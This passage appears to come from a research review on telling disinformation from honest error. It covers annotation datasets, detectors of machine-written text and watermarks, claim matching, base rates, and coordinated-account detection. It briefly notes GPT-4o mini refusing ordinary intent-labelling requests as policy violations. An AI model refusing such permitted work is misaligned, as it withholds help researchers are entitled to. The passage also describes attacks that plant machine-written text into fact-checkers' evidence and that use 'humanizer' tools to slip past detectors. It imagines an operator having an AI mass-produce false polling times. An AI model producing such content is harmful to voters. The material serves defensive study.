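MALINT's annotators labelled intent only for articles they had already judged to be disinformation. Its guidelines count falsehoods spread unintentionally as disinformation too, on the grounds that an author's intention "can only be presumed". Annotators then had to state the author's purpose in spreading disinformation.

Suppose a father sincerely believes that a vaccine injured his son and writes an article against vaccination. A man who sells fake remedies publishes a similar article that he knows to be false. Under the guidelines, both articles are disinformation, and both would probably get the label for promoting anti-scientific views. A system trained on such labels learns to estimate

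P(kind of intent | text, the article is disinformation)

To separate disinformation from honest error, it would have to estimate

P(the author meant to mislead | text, the article is false or misleading)

The guidelines effectively set the second probability to 1. The annotators' choices are consistent with this, since they almost always attributed at least one of the five aims to a misleading article's author. About 12% of all articles have one intent label and about 24% have several, which together cover nearly all of the 36.5% that count as disinformation.

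A stronger model might match the annotators' labels more often, but it would not solve this problem because those labels do not distinguish the father from the salesman.

### Who assigned the labels, and from what evidence

An earlier Polish project with the same lead researcher, described in *MIPD* (Modzelewski, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2024), did have separate labels for disinformation and honest error, which it called misinformation. Five professional fact-checkers labelled web articles from more than 400 sources, spending half an hour on average on each article with disinformation.

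Modzelewski and colleagues left articles labelled as misinformation out of their main dataset because they wanted to compare disinformation with credible articles, but it isn't clear that there were many to leave out. They report that 15,510 articles had two independent annotations. The experts could not agree on 49 of these and found another 105 too hard to decide, which leaves 15,356, exactly the number of credible and disinformation articles published. Either the researchers had removed the honest errors before this count, or the experts almost never used the misinformation label.

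The experts chose among nine intents after reading the article and rating the credibility of its source and, where known, its author. The ratings were not supposed to decide the choice of intent, but they could easily have influenced it. (MALINT's annotators did not see the ratings of sources.) The best model's F1 was 0.86 for negating scientific facts, but 0.30 for changing electoral beliefs and 0.27 for causing panic. The low scores may partly reflect that it is much harder to tell from an article whether its author wanted people to panic than whether it denies climate change, although rare labels are also harder for a model to learn.

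For *POLygraph* (2024), another Polish dataset, annotators answered the question "What do you think is the purpose of the news?" One possible answer was disinformation, defined as deliberately providing false information to gain something. The label therefore records an annotator's opinion of the author's intent. Annotators also noted whether they agreed with the text, so researchers can check whether people see deceit mainly in articles they disagree with. Other datasets would benefit from recording annotators' agreement too.

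*M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) takes its intent labels from fact-checks of claims with images, published by 22 organisations. GPT-4o extracted a description of the claimant's intent from each article where it found one. This produced 1,754 examples, with intents such as expressing sarcasm or supporting a political figure. The researchers checked all the test-set labels by hand, correcting them where needed, and found that 0.7% were at least partly wrong.

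That check shows that the labels match the fact-checkers' articles, but fact-checkers often cannot know what the people making the claims intended. Many of the intent labels also don't specify whether anyone meant to mislead. Someone who shares a fake photograph to support a politician may know that it is fake or may believe it is real.

Models did poorly at predicting these descriptions. GPT-4o mini often refused, treating the request as a possible policy violation. Geng and colleagues also tested whether knowing the intent helped models judge whether a claim was true. With the correct intent, GPT-4o mini's F1 rose only from 71.9 to 72.8 out of 100. With the correct context of the image, such as its date and location, it rose to 88.9. Only 489 of the 1,478 test claims had an intent label, so the benefit for those claims may have been larger than the average suggests. Even so, a small gain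 is what one would expect if a motive such as supporting a politician is only a weak clue to whether a claim is true.

*Why Misinformation is Created?* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses inferred intent to help classify articles as fake or real. The language model T5 answers a series of yes-or-no questions about each article, such as "Is this article smearing others?", and the system uses the answers in its classification. The model trains on its own answers rather than human labels because no true intent labels were available. Adding intent raised the average F1 by 1.04 to 1.75 points out of 100 on three datasets.

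One step in the training is unfortunate for anyone interested in honest error. Wang and colleagues assume that each intent goes with either fake or real articles, so that a biased article, for instance, tends to be fake. The weight of each article in training is

α = (α_E + α_V) / 2

where α_E measures how stable the model's answers are when it goes through the questions in reverse. α_V is 1 if the inferred intent fits the article's truth label and 0 if it does not. A false article with a harmless intent therefore counts for less, because the method treats the mismatch as a mistake by the model. So does an accurate article with a hostile intent. Some mismatches surely are mistakes, but the rule also gives less weight to honest errors and misleading truths, the cases that someone studying intent would most want the system to learn from.

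Some datasets avoid this problem. The MALINT paper mentions RMDM, a 2023 Vietnamese dataset by Nguyen and colleagues that labels unintentional errors and deliberate disinformation separately. This is a clear improvement if the labelers have evidence of what each author believed. Of the datasets discussed so far, only DeFaBel, the collection of German arguments, has such evidence from the writers themselves.

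### How well people recognise lies

Except in DeFaBel, the intent labels come from someone other than the text's author, or from a model. Some evidence on how far to trust such judgments comes from psychologists, who have spent decades testing whether people can tell when a stranger is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 studies with 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Since the studies usually contained equal numbers of each, guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

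This small advantage over guessing was consistent. More than three quarters of the 292 groups of judges who classified messages as lies or truths averaged above 50% accuracy, but fewer than one in seven averaged above 60%. The best group averaged 73%.

If 100 of the 1,000 people who post the false closing time for Ashby's polling stations mean to mislead, judges with average accuracy would identify 47 of them and wrongly accuse 351 (39%) of the 900 honest posters. Only 47 of the 398 people accused (about 12%) would be deceivers, compared with 10% of all the posters.

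The comparison with dataset annotators is loose. Most judges in these studies watched recordings of strangers, typically for less than a minute, without aids or special training. A fact-checker who spends half an hour on an article can look up its sources and find, for example, that someone has cut a quotation in half. That is much better evidence than an impression of honesty, so fact-checkers who have it may well beat 54%.

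The studies give a reason to be careful with agreement between annotators. Bond and DePaulo describe a worldwide stereotype of the liar as someone who fidgets and avoids eye contact, and suggest that people judge others by it. Two judges who share a stereotype will often agree even if it is wrong. Annotators may also share an idea of what a disinformation author sounds like. If so, their agreement would partly reflect that shared idea.

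### Measuring influence between posts

A person's other posts might reveal more about intent than a single text. In *This is Fake! Shared it by Mistake*, Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2022) draw on psychological research into why people spread falsehoods unintentionally. People are more likely to believe a story that fits their existing views, and they tend to follow what others around them say. Zhou and colleagues therefore assume that sharing a false article is more likely to be innocent when the post resembles the person's own earlier posts and other people's recent ones.

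They represent this with an influence graph, a network in which each post has links from earlier posts that might have influenced it. The strength of the link from post i to a later post j is

W_ij = S(A_i, A_j) × S(c_i, c_j) × e^(1 − Δt)

The first factor is the similarity of the news articles the two posts share, and the second is the similarity of what the users wrote about them. Both run from 0 to 1. Δt is the number of places between the posts in chronological order, so the last factor is 1 for the post immediately before, about 0.37 for the one before that and 0.14 for the third. Two posts are not linked if the same user shares the same article in both, because repeating a story is often a sign of deliberate spreading.

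Adding up the links into a post and multiplying the total by (e − 1)/e, or about 0.63, gives a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the post was heavily influenced and probably unintentional.

Suppose a local website publishes the false closing time for Ashby, and the neighbour shares the article. The three posts before hers are listed below, with invented similarities.

| Earlier post | Articles | Comments | Places back | Link |
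|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another resident shares the same article | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.0 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 |
| The neighbour shares an article on early voting | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.15 |
| A stranger shares a football report | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.01 |

The links add up to 1.06, so her score is about 0.67. Most of it comes from the resident who posted just before her.

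Suppose the operator waits until the neighbour has posted, then shares the same article and copies her comment. The link from her post to his has the maximum strength of 1, and the resident's post adds another 0.33. His score comes to about 0.88, so he looks more innocent than she does. If the clerk misreads a notice and is the first to post the mistake, no earlier post resembles his, so his score is close to zero and his honest mistake looks deliberate. The formula measures how much a post resembles earlier ones. That may be related to intent on average, but an operator can easily imitate other people, and an honest person can be the first to post a mistake.

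The formula also makes little use of a person's history. Its time factor shrinks so fast that the three preceding posts can supply 95% of the maximum score, so a user's earlier posts hardly matter unless they are among the last few in the whole collection. Zhou and colleagues also tried measuring time in units from seconds to days, but measuring it by the order of posts worked best in all their experiments.

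### How the sharers got their labels

To test the score, Zhou and colleagues needed to know which people had spread false stories on purpose. They took 300 Twitter posts sharing false articles from the MM-COVID and ReCOVery datasets. An expert on misinformation and a graduate student examined each post along with the user's profile and past activity, which took about five minutes per post. They judged whether the sharing was unintentional and rated their own confidence as 0, 0.5 or 1.

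The researchers kept a label only if both annotators agreed and neither was guessing. This left 119 posts, 60 labeled intentional and 59 unintentional. The annotators could not produce a usable label for the other 181 posts, 60% of the sample, even with access to the account's history. Those posts are presumably harder to label, so a method that does well on the 119 might do worse on ordinary posts.

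Both annotators were also more confident about intentional sharers than about unintentional ones. The expert's confidence averaged 0.93 for intentional sharers and 0.75 for unintentional ones, while the student's averaged 0.84 and 0.57. This may be because some accounts look obviously abusive, while innocent accounts show no equally clear sign of innocence.

Labelling thousands of posts by hand was impractical, so the researchers wrote a rule based on the annotators' explanations. It counts bots, trolls and "correctors" (people who mostly share false stories to point out that they are false) as intentional and everyone else as unintentional. Two outside services supplied the bot and troll scores. The rule matched the 119 human labels well (κ = 0.75), but the annotators had looked at the same kinds of clues, so this agreement does not independently confirm that either set of labels is right.

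### Why a significant difference does not identify anyone

Using the automatic labels, Zhou and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that intentional sharers had lower scores than unintentional ones. The averages were 0.55 for intentional and 0.58 for unintentional sharers on MM-COVID, and 0.61 and 0.62 on ReCOVery. Both differences were statistically significant, and they report the same pattern for the posts labelled by hand.

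A significant difference is one that would rarely arise by chance if the groups had the same true average. With enough posts, even a tiny difference passes this test. Suppose the scores in each group have a standard deviation of σ = 0.15, which is an assumption made here for illustration. MM-COVID has n₁ = 5,953 intentional posts and n₂ = 10,519 unintentional ones, so the standard error of the difference between the averages is

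σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ≈ 0.0024

The observed difference of 0.03 is about 12 times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Now suppose someone uses the score to judge individuals and calls every post below 0.565, halfway between the averages, intentional. If the scores follow a bell curve, the proportion of correct judgments in each group is

Φ(0.03 / 2σ) = Φ(0.1) ≈ 54%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. By coincidence, this equals the average accuracy of people judging lies. On ReCOVery, where the difference is 0.01, the same calculation gives 51%. Even if the standard deviation were only 0.05, accuracy on MM-COVID would be about 62%. More data would make the averages more precise, but it would not move the two groups further apart.

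Zhou and colleagues recognise that a threshold on the score is not enough to classify people. They planned a more complex classifier that would also use comments, likes and follows.

The score did better at helping to decide whether an article is false. A classifier that combined it with more than a hundred other features reached an AUC of about 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.90 for an earlier system. In another test, a neural network used the influence graph, which links posts, and the researchers then replaced those links with random ones. With 80% of the articles labelled, this lowered the AUC on ReCOVery from 0.881 to 0.674 but barely changed it on MM-COVID, from 0.905 to 0.902. As with the intent-based prompts and T5's questions, success at finding false articles does not directly show whether the system has identified anyone's intent.

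### Bots, trolls and people who correct the story

Another difficulty is that the automatic label "intentional" does not mean "intended to mislead". Correctors share a false story on purpose, but to inform people. They make up about 11% of the users labelled intentional in MM-COVID (463 of 4,285), though only 6 of 7,327 in ReCOVery. Zhou and colleagues hope their work will help platforms block malicious spreaders and treat innocent ones more gently. A platform that blocked everyone labelled "intentional" would also block people who were debunking the story.

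Bots make up a much larger share of the intentional users, about 75% in MM-COVID and 86% in ReCOVery. A bot can serve an operator who wants to deceive, but another may just repost every headline from a website its owner trusts. The comparison of averages therefore mostly shows whether posts by probable bots resemble the preceding posts less than other users' posts do.

Trolls are closer than bots to the usual idea of a malicious sharer, and an account's troll score correlates more strongly with its influence score (−0.36 to −0.58) than its bot score does (−0.24 to −0.32). The influence score therefore partly reflects how trolls behave. But abusive people can sincerely believe false stories. The rule also labels a polite human operator as unintentional, so the operator in Ashby could avoid suspicion by writing friendly posts himself.

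A current AI model that read an account's whole history would probably detect much more than a similarity score can, such as a user admitting in one post that a story is false and sharing it in the next. To measure the model's accuracy, researchers would still need a set of people whose intent they reliably knew, including honest ones.

The definition that Zhou and colleagues gave their annotators described unintentional sharers partly as people who would share less, or stop, once told that the story was false. Researchers could test this by sending corrections and recording what people do next. The clerk in Ashby would probably delete his post when he saw the election office's notice. But the operator might also delete his to avoid attention, and a sincere believer might reject the correction, so the response would not settle what anyone had intended. It would still show how a person acts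 after seeing the correct information, which neither the text of a post nor its resemblance to earlier posts can show.

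## What changes when false content is machine-written in large volume

The operator in Ashby no longer has to write his own posts. He can ask an AI model for a thousand versions of the false closing time and publish them from a thousand accounts. Detecting that a text is machine-written does not show that it is a lie, because it may be true, or false without anyone meaning to mislead.

| | Machine-written | False | Meant to mislead |
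|---|---|---|---|
| The operator orders a thousand posts saying that the polls close at 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The operator orders election-day posts about early-voting sites that close at 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A chatbot wrongly tells a resident that the polls close at 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The election office drafts its accurate notice with AI | Yes | No | No |
| The clerk misreads a notice | No | Yes | No |

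Chatbot mistakes can have serious effects even when nobody intends to deceive. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite the case of the chief of West Midlands Police, who apologised in January 2026 after an AI error helped justify a ban on fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv.

Software can also add errors to accurate text. *Humanized but Still True* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested 11 commercial "humanizers", tools that rewrite machine-written text so that detectors classify it as human. Each tool changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the changes were harmless because the quoted phrases were often just sample wordings, but ten of the 11 tools changed or dropped a number or name in at least 20% of documents. The exact shares are uncertain because each tool rewrote only 20 such documents.

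Suppose a local reporter ran an accurate article through one of these tools, and the tool changed the time the polls close from 8 p.m. to 6 p.m. The article would be machine-written and false. The reporter would have meant to mislead readers about who wrote it, but not about when the polls close.

### Whose intent counts

Whether a false claim is disinformation or an honest error depends on someone's state of mind, and when a model writes the text, it is not obvious whose. The simplest answer is to go by the person who publishes it. An operator who orders a thousand false posts is then spreading disinformation, while a neighbour who trusts a chatbot's false answer and passes it on to her friends is making an honest error, even if the same model wrote both texts.

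This answer does not cover a chatbot that gives a false closing time directly to a resident, because no person chose to publish that sentence. The company that built the chatbot knows it will sometimes be wrong, but, as with the *Onion*, foreseeing that some people will be misled is different from intending it. The same reasoning would not apply to a company that trained its chatbot to give one party's false account of an election.

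One could also attribute intent to the model itself. If a model gives a false answer because it serves some goal, and would answer truthfully if the goal were different, its behaviour at least resembles lying. Testing for this would require experiments under different conditions, since a single false answer could equally be a mistake.

A definition of disinformation can leave out intent, as Simion's does. Fallis's functional account could also cover a chatbot whose errors someone profits from. Both definitions count some honest errors as disinformation, as they do with human authors.

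The publisher's intent seems the best place to start when separating disinformation from honest error. By that standard, a chatbot's own mistake is misinformation but not disinformation, and it is an honest error only if the chatbot has beliefs.

The publisher may intend to mislead without having any particular sentence in mind. Suppose the operator asks for posts that will keep people in Ashby from voting, and the model makes up the 6 p.m. closing time. He may never have read that claim, but if he expected the posts to contain falsehoods, he meant to mislead. His instruction would be much better evidence of his intent than the posts, and it would cover all thousand of them. But a fact-verification system receives only the posts, because the instruction normally stays with the operator and whoever runs the model.

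### What detectors of machine authorship find

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether a detector could identify machine-made falsehoods by their writing style. After training on examples, it was about 95% accurate at telling purely human articles from ones that a model had extended, even when the model had added only one sentence.

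The researchers then had a model write both the true and the false text. The model answered questions about CNN articles, and people labelled each answer true or false. The true answers represented a responsible user who keeps only correct output, and the false ones represented an attacker who keeps only incorrect output. The detector was 71% accurate, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of that accuracy came from length, because false answers tended to be longer. On answers of up to ten words, accuracy was 62%. In another test, the researchers reversed statements in *New York Times* articles by adding or deleting words such as "not". With two changes per article, the detector was right 53% of the time.

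The models in this experiment are now very old, but a model can still write true and false sentences in much the same style, which is the main reason for the result. The experiment did not test the case where an operator asks for more alarming prose than a careful journalist would write. A detector could pick up that difference, but plenty of honest people write alarming prose too.

The experiment also did not include a user who accepts the model's answers without checking them. Such a user would publish some of the same false sentences as the attacker, and analyzing style could not distinguish the two.

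Detectors of machine authorship have since become very good on long texts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested them on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each recognised 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none.

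Desai and colleagues also asked models whether a person or an AI had come up with a text's ideas, as opposed to its wording. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right about 90% of the time. But knowing where the ideas came from does not show whether anyone believed them. The election office's notice and the operator's false posts could both be correctly labeled "human ideas" and "AI prose".

The documents in these tests averaged 751 words, while a claim such as "Polls close at 6 p.m. on Tuesday" has seven. A person or a machine could easily write that exact sentence, so an excellent result on essays gives little reason to expect one on a claim this short.

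Detectors also do less well on other material. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of original research abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and that GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 8.9%. Some of those flags may be correct, because researchers could already use AI to write abstracts in those years. After a commercial humanizer rewrote AI text, both detectors missed more than 96% of it. Wang and colleagues tested five other detectors on text that a freely available humanizer had rewritten. When set to wrongly flag 5% of human passages, the best detector caught 57% of the rewrites and the others caught between 5% and 20%.

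Watermarks are another way to identify machine-written text. As the model chooses each word, the software uses a secret key to slightly favour some of the acceptable words. A detector with the same key can check whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has watermarked Gemini's text this way since 2024, and that Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its new Claude models would do the same.

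Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of Google's method, SynthID-Text, on two freely available models. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, it detected 39% of marked 200-token passages (tokens are words or parts of words) and 56% to 59% of marked 400-token passages. The companies' own systems may do better, but outsiders cannot test them. Short factual statements are especially hard to mark because they leave little choice of words.

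A watermark also shows only that a model was involved. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Claude's mark can appear on text that a person wrote and Claude merely proofread or translated. Anyone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can leave the mark out, because they control how the model chooses words.

The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that supply AI models to make their output recognisable as artificial, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. Organisations that publish such content have separate duties to disclose it. Since 2 December 2026, the marking rule has also applied to systems that were on the market before August, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. These rules may help readers learn how a text was made,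 but they require the same mark on accurate and false text.

### How Full Fact established that AI was involved

Human investigators also find machine authorship hard to prove. In the October 2026 study by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, only 33 of the 112 Full Fact articles stated with certainty that AI was involved. Another 13 said "almost certainly" or something similar, and the remaining 66 used weaker language or did not assess how likely it was.

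Glitches, such as a soldier with three hands, were the most common evidence of AI use and appeared in 68 cases. In 63 cases, the content contradicted verified facts. For example, a fake picture showed Venezuela's president in different clothes from those he wore in real photographs of his arrest. Watermarks were the strongest evidence, but they were present in only 36 cases, and 13 of them were invisible without special software. In 11 cases, whoever posted the content admitted using AI.

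Much of this evidence is better at showing that something is false than that a machine made it. Full Fact doubted a picture of a satellite that Iran had supposedly shot down, partly because nobody had reported such an attack. That lack of reports would also count against a picture drawn by a person. Some fake recordings of Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, could have been made by a human impersonator, but Full Fact could still check whether he had announced the policies in them.

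The study calls its subject "AI-generated disinformation", but some of the accounts said they were satirical. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues think people probably made at least some of the political fakes for money rather than for a political goal. Someone who invents a government announcement to earn money from traffic still means to mislead, so the announcement would be disinformation under the working definition.

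Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of the fact-checks that Full Fact published in the study period, compared with 8% a year earlier. AI content probably did become more common, but the figures may not show by how much, because fact-checkers choose what to examine and may also have become more alert to AI. The study provides almost no evidence about machine-written text, since it covers 66 videos and 46 images, and only two entries included text from a chatbot.

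### Checking a million claims

Text is cheap to produce in volume, so the cost of checking it matters. The system with which Ullrich and Drchal won the 2025 AVeriTeC contest took 54 seconds per claim on one graphics card. A million claims would therefore take

1,000,000 × 54 seconds = 54,000,000 seconds = 15,000 machine-hours

A thousand cards could finish in 15 hours. If a card rents for a dollar an hour, the job would cost about $15,000. Even at an hour per claim, which is fast, a professional would need about 500 years of full-time work.

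The quality of the verdicts is the bigger problem. The system scored 0.33 in the contest, so if it did equally well on these claims, about 670,000 of the million would lack either the right label or good enough evidence. The fastest entry in the contest took 7 seconds per claim, which would reduce the total to about 1,900 hours, but it scored 0.20.

Many posts repeat the same claim, so a system can save time by checking it once. Claim matching does this by storing checked claims with their verdicts. The system turns each new claim into an embedding and finds the stored claim whose embedding is most similar. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the system reuses the old verdict. Otherwise, it runs a full check.

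If N is the number of claims, h the share that match, m the time to search the store and v the time for a full check, the total time is

T = N × m + (1 − h) × N × v

Ullrich and Drchal's system searches its stored passages in less than a second per claim, so one second is a cautious value for m. If 90% of the million claims match, the searches take about 280 hours and the remaining full checks take 1,500, for a total of about 1,780 hours instead of 15,000. If only half match, the total is about 7,780 hours. These figures leave out the time needed to turn each post into a claim. If the first verdict on a claim is wrong, matching also gives every later copy the same wrong verdict.

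This method can still work after ordinary rewording. "Voting in Ashby ends at six on Tuesday" shares few words with the original post, but a good embedding should place the two close together. "If you finish work at 6, you've missed your chance to vote" is harder to match because it only implies the closing time.

Lowering the threshold would catch more rewordings, but it would also produce false matches. "Polls in Ashby do *not* close at 6 p.m." is very similar to the false claim but means the opposite. A system that matched the two would label the correction "refuted". To avoid this, it can check that the new claim and the stored one mean the same thing before reusing the verdict, though this takes more time.

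Matching saves no work when the claims are different. A closing time of 5 p.m. is a new claim, and so is a closing time for the next town. A model can write a separate falsehood for every town in the country almost as easily as it can write a thousand versions of one falsehood. Storing evidence as well as verdicts helps, since Ashby's official notice is enough to refute every false closing time for Ashby, but the system still needs a notice for each of the other towns.

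A match also does not reveal intent. Knowing who posts near-identical claims, and when, can be informative, but this is evidence about the accounts rather than the claim.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a platform had a detector that caught 95% of disinformation and wrongly flagged only 2% of other posts. That would be far better than any attempt to predict intent described so far. Suppose the platform ran it on ten million posts, of which 0.1% were disinformation.

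| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Everything else | 9,990,000 | 199,800 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 209,300 |

Only 9,500 of the 209,300 flags are correct, or about 4.5%. In general, Bayes' rule gives

P(disinformation | flag) = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

where s is the share of disinformation that the detector catches, f is the share of other posts that it wrongly flags, and π is the share of all posts that are disinformation (the base rate).

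The detector would seem much better on a typical research dataset. In MALINT, for example, 36.5% of the articles are disinformation, and at that base rate about 96% of the detector's flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right on the platform, it could wrongly flag at most about 0.1% of other posts, and for nine in ten to be right, at most about 0.01%.

The best detectors of machine authorship reach a false-positive rate of 0.01% on some collections of long texts, but machine-written text is not necessarily disinformation. If two million of ten million posts are machine-written, including all 10,000 pieces of disinformation, even a perfect detector of machine authorship would flag all two million, and only 0.5% of them would be disinformation.

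When disinformation increases, a larger share of the flags are correct. If operators added 90,000 such posts to the original ten million, the first detector would catch 95,000 disinformation posts in total, and about 32% of its flags would be correct. But it would still wrongly flag the same 199,800 posts.

Human reviewers could check the flagged posts before the platform acted. Annotators in the study by Zhou and colleagues needed five minutes per post, and at that rate 209,300 posts would take about 17,400 hours. Those annotators could not agree on a confident label for 60% of the posts they examined, so many cases would probably remain unresolved.

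A second detector would be cheaper. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 69% of the posts that both flagged would be disinformation. In practice, both detectors would probably wrongly flag the same kinds of posts, such as satire, so the real figure would be lower.

### When planted text becomes evidence

So far, the false text has been in the claims. It can also get into the documents that a system trusts as evidence.

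In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) added machine-written articles to the Wikipedia pages used by three systems built for FEVER. The articles supported the claims being tested, but the correct label for every claim was either "refuted" or "not enough information".

| System | Accuracy with the original evidence | With at most one planted sentence per claim | With no such limit |
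|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 73% | 35% | 29% |
| KGAT | 71% | 34% | 29% |
| MLA | 76% | 61% | 52% |

Most of the changed verdicts became "supported", in line with the planted text. A single planted sentence caused most of the drop in accuracy for the two weaker systems. When Du and colleagues planted random Wikipedia sentences instead, accuracy fell by only about 7 percentage points, so the loss of displaced evidence does not explain the whole effect.

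Ordinary web content did much less harm. When Du and colleagues instead added articles from a collection of 74 million news stories, accuracy fell by only about 3 points in the two systems they tested. Unlike the planted articles, the news stories seldom addressed the exact claim.

This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of machine-written text. The text generator had the exact wording of each claim, which someone planting text in advance would usually have to guess. Few people have reason to write falsehoods about the obscure facts in FEVER, so the news stories contained little that supported the false claims. The experiment also assumed that the documents the systems search would include the planted articles, which are hard to get onto a well-guarded website.

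The three systems are much weaker than current models, which may be better at noticing an unreliable page. But a strong model can still do badly with poor evidence, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when Usmanova and colleagues tested it with a simple search. The pages it found were mostly unhelpful and had not been planted, so the result is only indirect evidence about deliberate attacks.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite a November 2025 Full Fact article reporting that Grok and the AI overviews in Google Lens, an image search tool, had both misidentified fake imagery as showing the Huntingdon train attack. Anyone who checked the images with these tools would have become more confident that the images were real.

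Du and colleagues hope that better detection of machine-written text, together with human audits of the evidence, will limit such attacks. Audits seem more promising, because a filter that removed all machine-written pages would remove the accurate notice that Ashby's election office drafted with AI and miss a false page that the operator wrote by hand.

A system would do better to check who published a page and whether that publisher is in a position to know. It could give the election office's site priority on polling hours and count ten copies of one article as a single source. Publishing in volume would then be less effective, because a thousand pages from unknown sites would not outweigh one official notice. These checks would not help if the official site were wrong or if someone had hacked it.

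Accurate evidence also offers some protection against planted text. The strongest system in Du and colleagues' experiment still labelled 72% of the false claims "refuted" after the attack, down from 79%. Its accuracy fell much further, from 73% to 32%, on claims for which Wikipedia had too little information. Planted text is most effective where nothing reliable contradicts it, so an election office can make an attack harder by publishing its hours early and making them easy to find through search engines.

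If Ashby's office does not do this, the operator's false page may be the only one that gives a closing time. A chatbot could use that page to tell the neighbour that the polls close at 6, and she might then post this for her friends. A fact-verification system that retrieved the same page would label her post "supported" and could label a later correction from the office "refuted".

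## Finding campaigns through coordination and provenance

The operator's posts about Ashby give little evidence of what he wants, but he runs a thousand accounts, and they may share the same links within minutes of one another. The neighbour has one account and posts about many other things. Investigators look at behaviour because it can differ even when people's posts are identical.

A group of accounts that keep trading names is more suspicious than one account that changes its name. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) reports 7,879 Twitter accounts that had used the same names as others. Some were apparently taking over other people's names and later giving them back, presumably for a ransom.

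### Measuring how alike accounts are

Many later methods resemble the one Pacheco and colleagues describe. Investigators record what each account shares and when, compute how similar each pair of accounts is, and link only the most similar pairs. Linked accounts form clusters, which a person should examine before drawing conclusions.

Popular items should count for less, since sharing a famous news story is no sign of coordination. One common solution is TF-IDF, the weighting that some systems use to find evidence. If N accounts are under study and n_i of them shared item i, the weight of that item for account a is

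w(a, i) = f(a, i) × log₁₀(N / n_i)

where f(a, i) is how often a shared it. The cosine similarity of accounts a and b is

S(a, b) = Σ w(a, i) w(b, i) / (√Σ w(a, i)² × √Σ w(b, i)²)

with each sum taken over all items. It is 0 for accounts with no items in common and 1 for accounts that share the same items in the same proportions.

Suppose investigators collect a week of posts from 1,000 accounts in the Ashby area. The operator runs two of these accounts, A and B, and the neighbour and another resident have one each.

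| Link | Accounts that shared it | Weight | A | B | Neighbour | Resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local news report on the election | 500 | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| False closing time for Ashby | 10 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| False closing time for the next town | 10 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Football fixtures | 100 | 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

For the operator's two accounts,

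S(A, B) = (2 × 2 + 2 × 2) / (√(0.3² + 2² + 2²) × √(2² + 2²)) ≈ 0.99

The neighbour's similarity is 0.64 to A, 0.63 to B and 0.46 to the resident. The resident's similarity is 0.03 to A and 0 to B. Without the weights, the neighbour and the resident would have a similarity of 0.82, the same as A and B, because each pair has two links in common.

With a cut-off of 0.9, only A and B form a cluster, but lowering it to 0.6 adds the neighbour, who only shared one false article. Investigators choose the cut-off, and a lower one catches more of the campaign but also more people like her.

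### Ruling out chance

In three of their five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the top 0.5% or 1% of similarities. But this cutoff would keep some similarities even in a dataset without a campaign. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) instead ask how often two independent accounts would act so close together by chance.

For each item that two accounts share, their program measures the average time between one account's action and the other's. It then redraws the times at random 100 times and counts the number r of random versions with an average gap at least as short. This gives

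p = (r + 1) / 101

If A and B post the false article two minutes apart and no random version has so short a gap, p is about 0.01. That is weak evidence on its own, because 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, and about 5,000 of those could reach 0.01 by chance if each pair shared one item. The method combines the p-values of all the items a pair shares and converts the combined p into a score, −ln(p) − 1, which should average 0 for unrelated pairs. It then looks for a group whose members score highly with one another.

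Small groups of coordinated accounts are hard to find in a large crowd. In theory, one standard test can detect a group of k accounts among n only if its pairs have an average score above √n / (k − 1). Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs an average above 1, while a group of 16 needs one above 6.7. A single shared item adds at most 3.6, so the 16 accounts would have to act together repeatedly. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) mentions a real campaign of that size, a 16-account network that promoted pro-Russian views in the Central African Republic.

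The result also depends on what "by chance" means. Without coordinating, two nurses who finish the same night shift may both post at 7 a.m., and thousands of people may react to breaking news within a minute. Iannucci and colleagues tested four ways of redrawing the times on 26 campaigns and seven kinds of action, such as reposting or using a hashtag. Each method keeps a different part of ordinary behaviour.

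| What the random times preserve | Cases in which detection should be easy | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the period in which anyone took this kind of action | 84% | 0.36 |
| The period in which each account was active | 81% | 0.40 |
| Each account's usual hours | 54% | 0.24 |
| The times at which each item spread | 36% | 0.18 |

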